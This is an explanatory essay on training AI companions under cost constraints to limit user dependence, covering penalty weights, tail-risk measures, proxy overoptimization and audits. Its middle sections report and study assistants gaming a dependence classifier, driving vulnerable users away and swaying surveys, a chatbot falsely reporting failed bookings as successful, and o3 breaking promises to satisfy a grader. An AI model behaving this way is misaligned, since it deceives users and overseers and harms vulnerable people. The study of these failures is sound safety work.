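As before, the survey's whole error range should fall on one side of the budget. With 5,000 replies, the 95% range around a 3% result is about 2.5% to 3.5%, but with 500 replies it is about 1.5% to 4.5%.

Late measurements can also make the penalty weight overshoot. If the developer changes the penalty weight every month but each measurement describes the assistant as it was 90 days earlier, the weight could rise three more times after the problem is fixed, from 12 to 18. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) had a milder version of this problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their penalty weights could stay high for too long after the model had met its constraint. They reduced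 the problem by giving past updates little influence on the next one.

Surveys can't score single replies, so step 3 needs a learned estimate of each reply's cost. The survey affects training only through the price, which gives the assistant little opportunity to learn how to influence survey answers. It has much more opportunity to learn to exploit the reply-level estimate, because training uses that estimate to score every reply.

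Another limitation, which Moskovitz and colleagues point out, is that the method's guarantees cover the average of the policies produced during training, while a company releases the last one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a large model's policies can't be averaged this way, and uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the cost exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead changes the updates so that the final policy converges. Both approaches still depend on an accurate cost estimate.

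### Severe cases hidden by an average

Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have no cost and the other 10 cost 100 each. The average is 10, comfortably within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They propose also limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share $q$ of episodes:

$$
\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)=\frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,
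$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed.

For an assistant, each user's history is an episode. The developer has to consider how rare the harm is when choosing $q$. Suppose the developer assigns a cost of 10 to severe dependence and 1 to mild dependence.

| | 200 mild cases | 20 severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 10,000 users | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average over the worst 10% (1,000 users) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
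| Average over the worst 0.2% (20 users) | 1 | 10 |

The difference would show up in a 0.2% tail but not in the 10% tail that Tetteh and Fleming use. However, a survey of 5,000 people would include only about 10 from the 0.2% tail, so the estimate would be rough.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) considers a stricter rule called stochastic dominance, which requires that, at every level of cost, the new version has no more users above that level than the old one. The rule needs no choice of $q$, but it often can't rank two versions. In the table, the left column has more people harmed at all and the right column has more people harmed severely, so neither dominates.

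Averages are even less reliable when costs can be negative. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is below zero, so the model passes, but the second response is unsafe. They started one experiment with a model that met its average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training on the average did not make it safer, but counting negative costs as zero reduced the number of unsafe responses.

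Tightening a cost budget doesn't always control the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard constrained methods on three tasks in which a simulated robot had to avoid hazards. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. When they tightened the constraints on one task with many hazards, the robot stopped earning reward, and its worst episodes were still far over budget. On two simulated running tasks, several methods controlled the worst episodes without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often the robot can be both safe and successful. A developer should therefore check whether there are many histories in which the assistant helped vulnerable users without harming them. If there are few, a stricter budget may only make the assistant useless to those users.

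A developer could also give each user a risk budget. In the earlier example, a week in which the assistant encouraged someone to confide in it instead of in their friends added about 0.75 percentage points to their risk. A budget of 5 points would run out in the seventh such week. One method that Tetteh and Fleming tested includes the remaining budget in the system's input. Giving an assistant this information would reveal which users are vulnerable, so a separate safeguard should enforce the limit.

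### Lowering the measure without lowering the harm

An assistant can meet its budget in at least four ways that don't help users.

| What the assistant learns to do | What the developer sees | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage people from voicing attachment | Fewer flags | Surveys of users without flags find more dependence than before |
| Drive vulnerable users away | Less dependence among current users | No improvement among everyone who started, including those who left |
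| Influence survey answers | Better self-reports | No change in sleep, contact with friends or how people cope with a planned break |
| Become cold and unhelpful | Less dependence | More failed tasks, complaints and unmet needs |

This can happen without a plan to deceive anyone. If replies that change the subject receive lower costs, training will make them more common. Similarly, an assistant that often says "you're always free to take a break" might persuade users that they have control without giving them any.

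Suppose the developer trains against the classifier that flagged 258 of the 10,000 users. The assistant learns to respond coolly to endearments, so people stop writing them. The classifier's detection rate falls from 80% to 30%. It also raises fewer false alarms, because users who were never dependent write fewer endearments too.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 200 | 200 |
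| Dependent users flagged | 160 | 60 |
| Other users flagged | 98 | 40 |
| Total flags | 258 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62% | 60% |
| Dependent users missed | 40 | 140 |

Flags have fallen by 61%, but nobody is better off. Correcting the flag rate with the classifier's old error rates exaggerates the apparent improvement. Before training, the correction gives the true rate of 2%. After training, it gives (0.01 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), which is zero, so the developer would wrongly conclude that dependence had disappeared.

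Checking the flagged users wouldn't help either, because about the same share of flags are correct as before. The missed cases are among unflagged users, whose rate of dependence has risen from 0.4% to 1.4%. A random survey of 2,000 of these users would find about 28 cases instead of 8, if they all answered accurately.

A developer can just as easily miss that its assistant is driving dependent users away. If 100 of the 200 dependent users move to a rival's app and are still dependent there, the developer will find 100 cases among its 9,900 remaining users and report that the rate has roughly halved.

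### How far training can push a proxy

Researchers have measured how proxies fail when models are optimised against them, mostly with models that are now old. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimised language models against these proxies. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

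For best-of-*N* sampling, the true score followed

$$
R(D)=D\,(a-bD),
$$

where $D$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's responses have moved from the original model's. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the true score peaks at $D=2$, and by $D=4$ all the improvement has gone. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $D(a-b\ln D)$, that also rises and then falls.

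Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Two hundred confirmed cases of dependence probably aren't enough for a cost model that can withstand much optimisation, although a confirmed case is not equivalent to a comparison between two responses. Removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences.

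Moskovitz and colleagues tried to keep training from pushing a score past the point where quality peaks. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, and scored its replies on how closely they matched a reference reply in wording and in intent. Pushing either score too high reduced quality, which they measured with a separate set of automatic metrics. They found the level of each score at which quality began to fall, and used Lagrange multipliers to hold both scores there. This gave better replies than a fixed weighting of the scores, even when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

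This is a reason not to drive the estimated cost of dependence to zero. The developer should stop at the point where the estimate begins to diverge from the survey results, and it can find that point only by continuing to survey users. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true measure.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why a proxy that looks good beforehand can fail. In one of its simulations, a few self-driving cars had to reduce everyone's commuting time, with average speed as the proxy. Under normal human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while the cars stuck behind them never arrived. An assistant that drives vulnerable users away improves its average in much the same way.

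Their main theorem limits how badly this can go. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a trusted base policy. Let $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ be the improvements over that policy in the proxy and the true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

$$
\Delta R\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta\tilde R-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),
$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the old one's. (For a cost, the reward is the cost with its sign reversed.) Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.27. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the lower limit is −0.45, so users may be worse off.

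The theorem measures change in the situations a policy leads to as well as in its individual actions. This matters for slow harm because small changes to each reply can gradually lead to a very different life for the user. In Laidlaw's simulation of insulin treatment, the base policy scored −72.6 for patient health. Training on a proxy that put too much weight on saving money gave a score of −599.0. Limiting changes to individual doses gave about −73, no better than the base policy. Limiting changes in the overall pattern of doses and glucose levels raised the score to −47.6.

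On a language model task with single replies, where the two kinds of limit are equivalent, unrestricted training reduced the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the usual KL limit instead raised the score to 16.81, and training with the $\chi^2$ limit raised it to 16.94.

### Learning what the grader wants

Williams and colleagues, whose therapy chatbot learned to target the most susceptible 2% of simulated users, also tried to stop harmful behaviour in another setting, where a chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. They used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but because the filter left the incentive in place, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

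Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved scores on standard safety tests. When a trained model could reason privately before replying, its reasoning usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A developer therefore shouldn't take caring language in a model's reasoning as evidence that the training cost is working.

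Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a more general habit of pleasing the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

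| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit of acting on such beliefs, though o3 is an older model and a released assistant would also have had safety training. More varied training might not remove the habit, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants scores as well as one that does what its developers intend.

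A developer could adapt this test to dependence by training one copy of the assistant on documents in which the cost estimator penalises expressions of attachment, and another on documents in which it penalises lost sleep. If the first copy avoids endearments and the second keeps people up late while telling them to rest, the assistant has learned to satisfy the estimator.

### Tests of training for wellbeing

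The newest tests show that training can change how assistants respond to attachment, but they don't show that users become less dependent. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the October 2025 update to GPT-5, but the improvement OpenAI reported was in the assistant's replies.

The way developers build such tests can hide new failures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card*, the company's offline tests are typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behaviour from past models. A model could learn not to repeat those mistakes but still make others that the tests don't contain.

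*MICA*, Zhang and colleagues' method for emotional support, uses simulated users. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a Lagrange multiplier to limit harm while rewarding both engagement and emotional alignment. Because the reward includes engagement, the cost estimate would have to detect nearly every case in which engagement harms someone. No published test yet appears to train an assistant against dependence measured in real users.

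Outside tests suggest much room for improvement. *CoMPASS* (2026) measured how far eight models from four companies, including each company's best free model in April 2026, encouraged users to treat them as friends or partners over several turns. All eight did so significantly in at least one scenario, with average scores from 0.139 to 0.987. Size didn't explain the differences, since a small Claude model had the lowest score and a small Gemini model scored 0.801. The researchers suspect that the differences come from post-training, the stage at which a training cost would apply. Eight models are too few to confirm this, but the sevenfold range suggests that developers have more control over this behaviour than the worst scores imply.

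### Comparing safeguards

The most useful safeguard is a measure that the developer never uses in training or to choose between versions. It should capture the harm in a different way from the training cost, so that the same trick can't improve both scores. *Tailored to you* includes a good example of a measure for reliance on tasks. Participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI, ten of which were impossible. The researchers counted how many of those ten each person copied, which tests what people do instead of what they report. To measure dependence, a developer could reserve planned breaks for the same purpose.

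Keeping a random group of users on the old model shows whether the new one has helped. If the classifier's flags fall by 61% in the new group but surveys find the same rate of dependence in both groups, the classifier has failed. The comparison also accounts for outside changes, such as a school holiday. It is slow and needs thousands of people, and if the old model is worse, the users kept on it continue to be harmed.

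Limiting how far the new model departs from a trusted one takes fewer resources and can be applied during training. But Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model. Laidlaw's results support also limiting changes in users' situations, which a developer could estimate from night use or contact with friends. This safeguard assumes that the trusted model does little harm. If that model makes 2% of users dependent, staying close to it will preserve much of that harm.

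Pessimistic estimates of harm reduce the risk that an assistant passes by chance because the sample is small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires a model to meet its limit with high probability, not only on average. Suppose a survey finds that 1.5% of users are dependent and the limit is 2%. With 1,000 replies, the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.1%, so the assistant fails. With 5,000, the bound is 1.8%, so it passes. This method does not correct for answers that the assistant has influenced.

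A developer can also make the learned cost pessimistic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, and a developer could train several cost models and use the highest estimate. That helps only where the models' errors differ. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a policy to search for high-scoring responses and trains the reward model to score them lower while still fitting the human labels. The equivalent for dependence would raise the estimated cost of replies that seem suspiciously harmless. Too much pessimism would make the assistant cold, and Harvard Gazette's account of the grief that followed colder updates suggests that some people would suffer.

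A company that uses the measure only for audits, not training, may still use it to choose which model to release. Suppose the company develops 20 versions, all with a true dependence rate of 3%, and surveys 1,000 users of each. Each version has about a 3% chance of scoring 2% or less by luck, so the chance that at least one will score that low is roughly even. The company should survey a new group of users before releasing the version it chooses, and record how many versions it tried.

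### Whether to train on the measure at all

The best argument for training on a measure of harm is that training without one isn't neutral. Anderson and colleagues argue that developers already optimise for engagement and approval, which affect people's lives in ways nobody audits. If a company adds reminders and breaks to the product but training still rewards immediate approval, the model's behaviour will keep undermining them. The problem probably won't disappear by itself, since Sharma and colleagues found that using an ordinary preference model to select replies barely changed how often those replies were disempowering. Gao's curves also rise before they fall, so moderate optimisation for an imperfect measure can do some good.

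Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train for long-term wellbeing. Developers would at first use follow-up surveys only for evaluation, then train on those that researchers have validated. Users could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule it.

The best argument against training on a measure of dependence is that good measures are scarce and hard to replace. If training corrupts the measure, the developer can no longer tell whether anything else works. The measures are also immature. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show true attachment or behavioural addiction to robots and chatbots. A training cost based on today's attachment scales could therefore penalise harmless relationships. Anderson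 and colleagues accept that follow-up data may be noisy, biased and intrusive, and that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults and labels.

The case against training on a measure is stronger for survey scores and whole-user estimates than for specific behaviours. If a randomised trial shows that delaying goodbyes makes people dependent, a developer can penalise that behaviour directly and check whether the assistant still does it. The developer can use survey results to set the size of the penalty and reserve planned breaks from the assistant for audits. If fewer cases are flagged but the surveys show no drop in harm, the developer should stop increasing the penalty and collect new labels, because a larger penalty would probably hide more cases.
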